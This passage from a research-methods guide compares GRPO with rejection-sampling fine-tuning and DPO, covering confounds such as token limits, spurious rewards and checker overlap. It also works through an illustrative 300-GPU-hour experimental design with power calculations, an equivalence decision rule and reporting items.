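GRPO learns nothing from prompts that the policy always or never solves, so it acts partly as a data filter. If filtering were its main advantage, a simpler method should do as well on the filtered prompts. Chaudhry tested this by running both GRPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) on three prompt sets: 100 easy prompts, 100 of mixed difficulty, and the 73 mixed prompts that the starting model sometimes solved. All 18 runs, three per combination, trained the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with LoRA on counting puzzles, using the same checker and a limit of 4,352 tokens per response.

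Chaudhry registered the hypotheses, predictions and success criterion in September 2026, before the first training run. The main predictions were that mixed difficulty would help both methods and that giving RFT the filtered prompts would close most of its gap with GRPO. A gap would count if it was more than twice the pooled standard deviation between seeds and had the same sign on 200 harder problems.

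RFT also received 27 tuning runs, covering three learning rates and three numbers of passes for each prompt set. GRPO used an existing recipe without any search, so a GRPO win would be hard to attribute to poor tuning of RFT. The starting model scored 67.3% on the 300 test problems.

| Prompts | RFT | GRPO | Gap in points (95% interval) | Steps, RFT / GRPO | Training tokens in millions, RFT / GRPO |
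|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) | 6,920 / 300 | 47.2 / 12.4 |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) | 1,992 / 300 | 15.9 / 23.0 |
| Filtered | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) | 1,664 / 300 | 13.4 / 20.6 |

All three gaps met the criterion. Contrary to the prediction, filtering the prompts did not help RFT. The gaps on easy and mixed prompts give little sign that the differences between methods depend on prompt difficulty.

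The registered comparison was the one with the 10.9-point difference. Its plan called for equal sampling budgets, but RFT had only the 14,016 responses that belonged to its 73 prompts, while GRPO sampled 19,200. Both methods had 19,200 responses on the easy and mixed prompts, but Chaudhry added those comparisons after seeing the test results. The comparisons partly offset each other's weaknesses, and together they make it unlikely that extra rollouts produced the lead.

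The unequal steps and tokens are harder to rule out as a cause. On easy prompts, RFT took 23 times as many steps as GRPO and trained on nearly four times as many tokens, so GRPO didn't win there by training more. On the other two sets, GRPO trained on about 50% more tokens than RFT, which may have contributed to its lead. Repeating the same responses four to eight times could also have hurt RFT. Tuning runs with only two passes did no better, but each was a single run scored on 100 problems. No RFT arm stopped at 300 steps, and no pair of arms was matched on tokens.

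RFT's data was also heavily skewed towards easy problems, because RFT kept every correct response. Hard prompts made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 responses RFT trained on. GRPO sampled eight responses each time it drew a prompt, regardless of difficulty. This difference could matter a great deal, because 85% of GRPO's gain on mixed prompts came from hard test problems, where it scored 58.0%, compared with 29.0% for the starting model. Limiting the number of responses RFT keeps per prompt would test this explanation.

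Chaudhry tried to measure how much fresh responses contribute by running an iterated version of RFT that sampled from the latest policy in each of three rounds. This version scored 70.1% on the filtered prompts, recovering 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. That share is only approximate because the iterated version also took more steps and trained on more responses than ordinary RFT, and the gain is not much larger than the differences Chaudhry found between test machines.

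The remaining 7.7 points reflect several differences. GRPO learned from wrong answers, compared answers within a group, refreshed its responses 300 times instead of three, used five times the learning rate and sampled more rollouts. Chaudhry cites two 2025 studies (Xiong et al.; Samineni et al.) in which filtered fine-tuning came close to GRPO when it sampled from the current policy at every iteration. More frequent refreshing might therefore close much of the gap. Training DPO on right and wrong answers from RFT's stored responses would be a useful next arm, because it would add wrong answers without refreshing the responses.

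GRPO's test responses were longer than RFT's, so more of them hit the token limit and counted as wrong (8.7% on mixed prompts, compared with 2.0% for RFT). Even if every cut-off RFT response had been right and every cut-off GRPO response wrong, GRPO would still lead by 6.0 to 7.8 points across the three prompt sets. On the harder problems, the limit cut off 20–55% of GRPO's responses in most runs, too many to draw a firm conclusion. When Chaudhry doubled the limit at test time for the models trained on filtered prompts, GRPO's lead grew to 15.0 points on the main test and 11.5 on the harder one.

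### When the training reward is also the test score

In Chaudhry's study, both methods learned from the checker that marked the test, but in many comparisons only one arm does. A GRPO arm that trains on the test's own checker can learn the answer format it accepts, its token limit and its mistakes, while a DPO arm trained on chat preferences cannot. The GRPO arm may then win without being better at mathematics. The win is still useful to someone who will use the model under exactly those rules.

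Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, measured how much of a gain comes from learning to finish within the token limit. Let $f$ be the share of responses that finish and $a$ the accuracy of those that do, so that the score is $fa$. The change from the starting model to the trained one splits exactly into

$$\Delta(fa)=\underbrace{\Delta f\cdot a_{\text{trained}}}_{\text{finishing}}+\underbrace{f_{\text{start}}\cdot\Delta a}_{\text{reliability}}.$$

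Suppose training raises $f$ from 60% to 90% and $a$ from 80% to 82%. The score rises from 48.0% to 73.8%, and finishing accounts for 24.6 of the 25.8 points. (The full method also separates out problems that only one of the models can solve.)

Yang compared 20 released reasoning models with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. With limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, 82% of the changes in score came from changes in how often the models finished their responses within the limit. On problems where reinforcement learning had helped at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44%, but the starting models reached 80% when they had 64,000 tokens. The accuracy of finished physics responses also rose, however, in all sixteen models that had trained with limits their starting models rarely reached.

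The same split works for a DPO arm and a GRPO arm. Yang recommends testing at or above the token limit used in training, which removes much of the finishing effect. Researchers can address overlap more generally by adding a score that no arm trained on, such as a different checker with a different answer format. The same precaution applies to learned rewards, and Tang and colleagues used a separate model as the judge for this reason.

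### Gains from uninformative rewards

Some models improve even when the reward does not favor correct answers. According to *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026), Shao and colleagues (2025) discovered that models such as Qwen2.5-Math became substantially more accurate after training with random or incorrect rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) defines three rewards of this kind. A random reward gives each response 1 or 0 with equal probability, an inverted reward gives 1 only to wrong answers, and a third gives 1 to responses that match an incorrect answer the model often produces.

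The random case is puzzling because such a reward shouldn't push the policy in any direction. The advantage $\hat A$ is independent of the response and averages zero, so the expected update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat A\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)\big]=0.$$

This holds only without clipping. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes the policy's entropy, or how varied its choices are. This change could raise accuracy if the model already tends towards correct answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* proposes that training activates memorized answers to test questions, and *Reasoning or Memorization?* also attributes the gains to contaminated test data. These explanations are compatible, and their relative importance probably depends on the model and the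 benchmark.

Chaudhry ran two controls with GRPO on the mixed prompts. One used random rewards, and the other rewarded any response that stated a final answer within the token limit, correct or not. The table gives accuracy on the counting test at temperatures 0 and 1, and on 500 problems from GSM8K.

| Reward | Counting, temperature 0 | Counting, temperature 1 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 67.3% | 42.5% | 88.0% |
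| Random | 47.7% | 33.6% | 85.0% |
| Format only | 63.7% | 60.3% | 93.2% |
| Correct answer | 78.8% | 77.1% | 92.7% |

On the counting test at temperature zero, only the correctness reward helped. With sampling, the format reward produced about half of the full gain. On GSM8K, the format reward did as well as the correctness reward, so a researcher who had tested only on GSM8K might have mistaken better formatting for better arithmetic. Each control had only one seed, but the 15-point gap between the two rewards on the counting test is large compared with the differences between GRPO's seeds.

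The random reward lowered accuracy in every column, whereas it raised accuracy in Shao and colleagues' experiments. Chaudhry made only one update per batch, so clipping had no effect, and the result is consistent with the explanation that clipping caused the earlier gains. But the model and the task also differed, and we can't tell from one run which of the three differences mattered.

These gains can distort a comparison between methods if one arm gets them and the other doesn't. Suppose GRPO raises a model's score by 20 points with a real checker and by 15 with random rewards. The checker's information then accounts for only five points. If DPO raises the score by 12 points with real preference labels and by 2 with randomly assigned ones, its labels account for ten points, so DPO has gained more from its feedback even though GRPO has the higher score. Someone choosing a recipe for that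 model can still prefer GRPO, but shouldn't expect the same lead on another model. An arm rewarded only for format, a second model family and test questions written after the model's release would help show how far the result extends.

### Findings and the conclusions they permit

Each conclusion in the table assumes that the difference is too large to be chance, except where the finding is a tie.

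| Finding | Strongest conclusion | Control that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a checker beats DPO on public chat preferences in mathematics | The GRPO recipe, including its data, is better for this task and budget | Make DPO pairs from the same prompts, starting model and checker |
| GRPO beats offline DPO with the same prompts and checker | Fresh responses and GRPO's loss are better in combination | Add an online DPO arm |
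| Online DPO and GRPO get similar scores | The test found no difference between the two ways of using fresh responses | Repeat the training and test for equivalence within a margin set in advance |
| PPO beats DPO on the same labelled pairs | PPO with its reward model makes better use of those labels | Train online DPO with the same reward model |
| PPO overtakes DPO after changes to its implementation, as in Xu and colleagues' study | The earlier PPO result understated what PPO can do | Tune DPO equally |
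| GRPO beats fine-tuning on its own correct answers, with equal prompts and rollouts | GRPO makes better use of that sampling budget than this fine-tuning recipe | Limit responses per prompt, refresh them more often and match training tokens |
| GRPO with a checker beats the starting model | This training setup raises the score of this model | Add random and format-only rewards, and a second model family |
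| GRPO wins at the token limit it trained with | GRPO is better within that limit | Test at a higher limit and report the share of unfinished responses |
| The ranking reverses between a small and a large model, as in Li's study | The ranking differs between the two setups | Use the same fine-tuning method and answer-marking rule at both sizes |

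## A comparison designed from a fixed budget

Suppose a researcher has 300 GPU-hours on rented H100s and wants to train a small open model to solve word problems like the one about Mia's pencils. The illustrative plan below uses invented running times, accuracies and spreads, chosen to fit the FLOP rule and published runs. Only the figures credited to a named study are real.

The model has 1.5 billion parameters and can already follow instructions. The researcher has 8,000 problems with stored numerical answers and one checker, which compares the final number in a response with the stored answer.

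### The question and the three arms

The question has to be narrow enough to answer with a budget of 300 hours. The researcher asks whether GRPO or DPO makes this model more accurate on new problems of the same kind, given 1,000 problems and three GPU-hours per run. This is a recipe question with one main comparison. PPO is a third arm, and the researcher treats its results as exploratory.

- **DPO** samples 16 responses to each problem from the starting model. The checker marks them, and each preference pair joins a right response to a wrong one.
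- **PPO** samples eight rollouts per prompt from the current policy, takes the checker's verdict as the reward and trains a value model.
- **GRPO** uses the same number of rollouts and the same checker, with the group's mean as the baseline.

All three arms share the starting checkpoint, the problems, the checker, the prompt and the limit on response length. They also get the same GPU time for training and for tuning, and use the same type of GPU and the same software library. DPO's GPU time includes sampling its responses.

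The arms may differ in when they sample responses, how many they use, their loss and their own settings, such as the learning rate. If GRPO wins, the result therefore reflects the combined effect of its fresh responses and its loss.

### A pilot for costs and spread

The researcher begins with three full-length runs per arm at published default settings, which take 29 GPU-hours. In this example, a GRPO step with 64 prompts takes 20 seconds to generate rollouts and 10 to train on them. A PPO step takes 40 seconds, because the value model doubles the training time. A DPO step with 64 pairs takes three seconds, and each DPO run starts with ten minutes of sampling.

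The pilot also shows whether the starting model can earn any reward, which is better to learn before using the other 271 hours. In *WinDOM*, GRPO applied directly to a two-billion-parameter model failed because badly formatted answers dominated the early reward.

It also estimates $\sigma$, the standard deviation between training seeds. Borrowing a published value is risky because reported values differ widely. Gkountouras and colleagues measured 0.3 points over three runs of their method, while Kirouane and Petrocheilos measured 4.4 and found that training variation was about twice the sampling error of their 1,000-question test. If nine runs across the three arms gave a pooled estimate of two points, the true $\sigma$ could still be anywhere from 1.3 to 4.4 points. Pooling also assumes that $\sigma$ is the same in every arm.

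The pilot runs stay out of the final analysis. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), which tests whether a model keeps its accuracy on other tasks after DPO, shows why this matters. The researchers ran a pilot on two seeds, froze their plan, then ran six more seeds and included all eight in the final analysis. Because training was deterministic, the two pilot seeds reproduced weights that had already shaped the plan, so only the other six provided new evidence.

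### The data cap, two step limits and the tuning allowance

After removing near-copies, the researcher sets aside 4,000 problems for the final test and 500 for choosing settings. The other 3,500 form the training pool. For each training seed, the researcher randomly draws 1,000 problems from this pool and uses them in all three arms. The spread between seeds then includes variation from which problems were drawn, although the result still applies only to training sets of about this size.

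The researcher sets limits of one and three GPU-hours and uses the pilot to convert them into steps.

| Arm | Seconds per step | Steps in one hour | Steps in three hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 | 1,000 | 3,400 |
| PPO | 40 | 90 | 270 |
| GRPO | 30 | 120 | 360 |

Fixing the number of steps in advance prevents a slow machine from shortening a run and gives the learning-rate schedule a known end. Three hours is a realistic run length for a model of this size. Chen and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model with GRPO on an H200 in under two hours per run, on average.

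One run can serve both limits if the learning rate stays constant until the last 10% of each limit, then falls to zero. The decay for the first limit runs on a separate branch, which adds six minutes and brings each run to 3.1 hours.

The step counts are upper limits. DPO may perform best long before step 3,400, so the researcher tunes the number of steps in every arm.

Each arm gets 21 hours of tuning. The researcher tries the published defaults and 11 random settings at the one-hour limit, then trains the best three at the three-hour limit and picks the one with the highest score on the 500 selection problems. At each stage, every trial has the same GPU time limit, so giving each arm the same number of trials also gives it the same compute allowance. The tuning runs use seeds that are not used anywhere else.

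### Dividing the money between seeds and questions

The final runs have to share what remains between more training seeds and more test questions. If each arm has $S$ seeds, and all the policies answer the same $n$ questions, the variance of the gap between two arms is roughly

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{gap})\approx\frac{2\sigma^2}{S}+\frac{d}{n},$$

where $d$ is the share of questions on which the arms disagree. The first term is the variation between training runs, and the second comes from the paired test. The smallest detectable gap is 2.80 times the square root of the sum.

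With $\sigma=2$ points, $S=5$, $n=1{,}000$ and $d=20\%$, the two terms are 1.6 and 2.0 squared points. The standard error is $\sqrt{3.6}=1.9$ points, so the smallest detectable gap is 5.3 points. The table shows how more seeds or questions would change this gap, and how much GPU time it would take to train and test all three arms.

| Seeds per arm | Questions | Smallest detectable gap, points | GPU-hours |
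|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5.3 | 47 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 4.7 | 95 |
| 5 | 4,000 | 4.1 | 48 |
| 10 | 4,000 | 3.2 | 97 |
| 18 | 4,000 | 2.7 | 174 |

Quadrupling the questions takes one more GPU-hour and helps twice as much as doubling the seeds, which takes 47 more. The best split follows from the prices. Suppose an arm has $B$ hours, each run takes $c_t$ hours to train, and testing a run takes $c_q$ hours per question. Then $S=B/(c_t+nc_q)$, and the variance becomes

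$$\frac{2\sigma^2(c_t+nc_q)}{B}+\frac dn.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives $n=\sqrt{dB/(2\sigma^2c_q)}$. With 58 hours per arm and 0.08 seconds of testing per question (one answer at each step limit), the best number of questions is about 26,000. The researcher has only 4,000 to spare, so they should use them all and use the rest of the budget for seeds.

The answer reverses if someone has to write the questions. At 50 cents each, 3,000 more questions would cost \$1,500, while 47 GPU-hours at \$3 an hour would cost \$141.

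Adding new questions reduces measurement error more than repeating the same ones. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) reports a test of this on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In a 30-question pilot, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, so the resulting plan added questions first. A simpler plan that used two thirds of its calls on repeats had 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error.

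*Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) applies the same kind of planning to systems that search for documents before they answer. It uses an earlier set of 96 questions to predict the precision of different ways to split a token budget, such as 446 questions with one reading of the evidence per search or 174 with five. The researchers fixed the budget and the main comparison before making the new calls.

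The $d/n$ term in the variance formula is usually too large because it treats every disagreement as a lasting difference between the arms on that question. Some disagreements come from chance in the sampled answers or in one training run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates these sources by applying the law of total variance to the paired difference. Chance disagreements average out over seeds, and $\sigma$ already includes them. If they made up half of the 20%, the five-seed design with 1,000 questions could detect 4.5 points instead of 5.3.

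The formula also assumes that the arms have the same $\sigma$ and vary independently, although sharing training problems may make their scores rise and fall together. The factor of 2.80 assumes that $\sigma$ is known. If $\sigma$ were actually 4.4 points, the top of the pilot's range, even 18 seeds and 4,000 questions could detect only gaps of about 4.6 points or more.

The plan uses 18 seeds per arm:

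| Stage | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Pilot, 9 runs | 29 |
| Tuning, 21 hours per arm | 63 |
| Final runs, 54 in all, with testing | 174 |
| Reserve for failed jobs | 34 |
| **Total** | **300** |

The reserve covers about ten reruns after hardware faults. A run that collapses during training does not count as a hardware fault and keeps its low score, because anyone who used an unstable method would face the same collapses.

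### The decision rule

Before the final runs, the researcher writes down how to calculate the gap and what to conclude from it. For each test question, the calculation takes the share of GRPO's 18 runs that answered correctly and subtracts DPO's share. The gap is the average of these differences, and its standard error comes from

$$\mathrm{SE}^2=\frac{s_A^2+s_B^2}{S}+\frac{s_g^2}{n}.$$

Here $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of each arm's scores across seeds, and $s_g$ is the standard deviation across questions of the difference between the arms. The formula counts a little of the chance variation twice, so it is slightly cautious. With 18 seeds per arm, the 95% interval extends 2.03 standard errors on each side of the gap, and the 90% interval extends 1.69.

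The rule has three outcomes, with a margin of three points:

1. The arms are **equivalent within three points** if the 90% interval lies entirely between $-3$ and $+3$.
2. Otherwise, **one arm is better** if the 95% interval excludes zero.
3. In all other cases, the result is **inconclusive**.

If the standard error comes out at 0.97 points, as planned, three possible results would lead to three different conclusions.

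| GRPO's lead | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 1.8 to 5.0 | 1.4 to 5.4 | GRPO is better |
| 0.6 | −1.0 to 2.2 | −1.4 to 2.6 | Equivalent within three points |
| 1.7 | 0.1 to 3.3 | −0.3 to 3.7 | Inconclusive |

Two one-sided tests (TOST) against this margin determine the equivalence outcome. An estimated lead of 0.6 is $3.6/0.97=3.7$ standard errors above $-3$ and $2.4/0.97=2.5$ below $+3$. Both exceed the critical value of 1.69, so the data rule out a gap of three points or more in either direction.

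If the true gap is zero, the 18-seed plan has an 84% chance of showing equivalence. The design with five seeds and 1,000 questions would have almost no chance, because its 90% interval would extend more than three points on each side and wouldn't fit within the margin even if the measured gap were zero.

Equivalence comes first in the rule because a gap can be statistically detectable and still lie within the margin, as some did in *NOLLI*. If $\sigma$ turned out to be only one point, a lead of 1.65 points would satisfy both conditions. The researcher has already decided that gaps below three points are too small to matter, so they would conclude equivalence and report the 1.65-point lead alongside it.

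The margin should depend on the decision the result will inform. Here, GRPO needs a fast sampler and more engineering than DPO, and the researcher wouldn't take on that work for a gain of less than three points. Someone who already has a working sampler might choose a margin of one point, which would need many more runs.

A small change in the equivalence margin can change the result of a comparison. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compares ten pairs of router designs for a mixture-of-experts model. Five pairs count as equivalent with a margin of 0.02 in the loss, and all ten do with a margin of 0.03.

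*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) at least gives a reason for its equivalence margin of 0.03, which is twice the tolerance of 0.015 that the researchers had measured. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* usually uses a margin of 0.02, but reduces it to 0.01 in four studies where the gain under test was 0.008. Even the smaller margin exceeds that gain, so a method could deliver the whole gain and still count as equivalent.

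Working backwards from the data to the narrowest margin that passes is different from setting a margin in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such margins exclusion bounds because they show only how large an effect the data rule out. One of its replications found an effect of $-0.08$ standard deviations with a bound of 0.43, which the paper describes as inconclusive.

The rule applies to the comparison of GRPO with DPO at the three-hour limit. The researcher also publishes the gap at one hour, in case the leader changes between one and three hours, and corrects the comparisons with PPO for multiple testing.

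### What to cut when the budget shrinks

If the researcher has only 150 hours, the PPO arm should be the first to be cut. With all three arms, the same pilot and tuning, and a reserve of 15 hours, the researcher could run four seeds per arm and detect a gap of 4.4 points or more. Without PPO, the researcher could run 11 seeds per arm, and the smallest detectable gap would fall to 3.1 points. The researcher would lose the exploratory comparisons but could still answer the main question.

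Extra tasks are the next thing to cut. This plan covers only mathematics, but a larger plan might also train every arm on programming. Splitting 18 seeds equally between the two tasks would raise the smallest detectable gap on each from 2.7 points to about 3.3, if both had the same spread and test size. A clear result on mathematics is usually more useful than uncertain results on both tasks, provided that the researcher doesn't generalize it to programming.

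Shortening the test is not worthwhile here. Going from 4,000 questions to 1,000 would save less than four GPU-hours but raise the smallest detectable gap to 4.4 points.

Three parts of the plan should stay however small the budget is:

- **Separate selection data.** Choosing among 12 settings on the test questions would inflate the winner's score, just as choosing among checkpoints would.
- **Repeated seeds.** With one run per arm, the researcher can't estimate $\sigma$ from the final runs, so the decision rule has nothing to work with.
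- **The untrained baseline.** Testing the starting model takes only a few minutes and shows whether the winner improved on it at all.

Chen and colleagues tested six ways of training Olmo-3-7B, and three of them finished below the untrained model's 59.9%. One of the three, SCoRe, scored 59.3% and would have looked like an improvement over supervised fine-tuning, at 58.2%, if the table had left out the untrained model.

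Using a published score for the starting model instead of measuring it is risky. Verma reports that the same checkpoint averaged 30.8% in one evaluation with 500 samples per dataset and about 23.1% in another, and he hasn't been able to reconcile the two scores. He therefore insists on evaluating the trained model and its baseline with the same script.

### What to report

*FSPO* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a GRPO study, offers a useful format for reporting budgets. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair structured data. Their method adjusts GRPO's settings during training, including the group size and the KL penalty, and they compared it with other ways of controlling the same settings.

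Every run had the same limits of 12.583 million training tokens, 1,536 optimizer steps and 9.60 GPU-hours. The paper's resource table reports actual use for five methods, all within 5% of each limit, so unequal training budgets are unlikely to explain the differences between them.

Hu and colleagues list the compute used for tuning separately. PB2, a competitor to FSPO, trains four copies of the model and adjusts their settings along the way. It used 9.58 GPU-hours per copy, similar to FSPO's 9.29. With all four copies and the search included, PB2 used 40.73 GPU-hours per seed and FSPO used 10.56.

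The accuracy results warrant more caution. FSPO beat one competitor, a contextual bandit, by 2.55, 2.31 and 2.40 points on three seeds. The standard deviation of these margins is 0.12 points, far below the spread in most studies that repeated training runs, so another group should reproduce it before anyone plans a study around it. The main results table also has no row for the untrained model, so it shows which controller did best but not how much any of them improved the model.

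*Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026), a study of pretraining, is a good model for the test itself. It shows every seed separately and keeps exploratory seeds apart from replications. For each pair of runs, it reports how many questions both got right, only one got right, and both got wrong. Readers can use those counts to repeat the paired test or plan a new one.

The table lists what the 300-hour comparison should publish, with an example of each item.

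| Item | In the 300-hour plan | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Main comparison, margin and decision rule, dated before the final runs, and any later changes | *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* fixed its hypotheses, margins, budgets and seeds in advance |
| Limits per run | 1,000 problems; one and three GPU-hours; the step limits for each arm | Hu and colleagues: 12.583 million tokens, 1,536 steps, 9.60 GPU-hours |
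| Actual use | Steps, tokens, FLOPs and GPU-hours, including DPO's sampling | Hu and colleagues, for FSPO: 12.16 million tokens, 1,531 steps, 9.29 GPU-hours |
| Tuning | Search ranges, all 15 trials per arm, chosen settings and total hours | Hu and colleagues, for FSPO: 1.27 GPU-hours per seed for fitting, calibration and search |
| Seeds | Separate lists for the pilot, tuning and final runs, and what each seed controls | *WinDOM*: the seed sets the training prompts, their order and the rollouts |
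| Untrained model | Accuracy with the same prompt, checker and length limit | Chen and colleagues, for Qwen3-8B: 59.4% untrained, 63.1% after GRPO |
| Scores | All 18 per arm at both limits, with the gap and its intervals | Hu and colleagues: the lead on each of three seeds |
| Answers | Questions that both arms, one arm or neither got right, and the share of unfinished responses | *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*: all four counts for each pair of runs |
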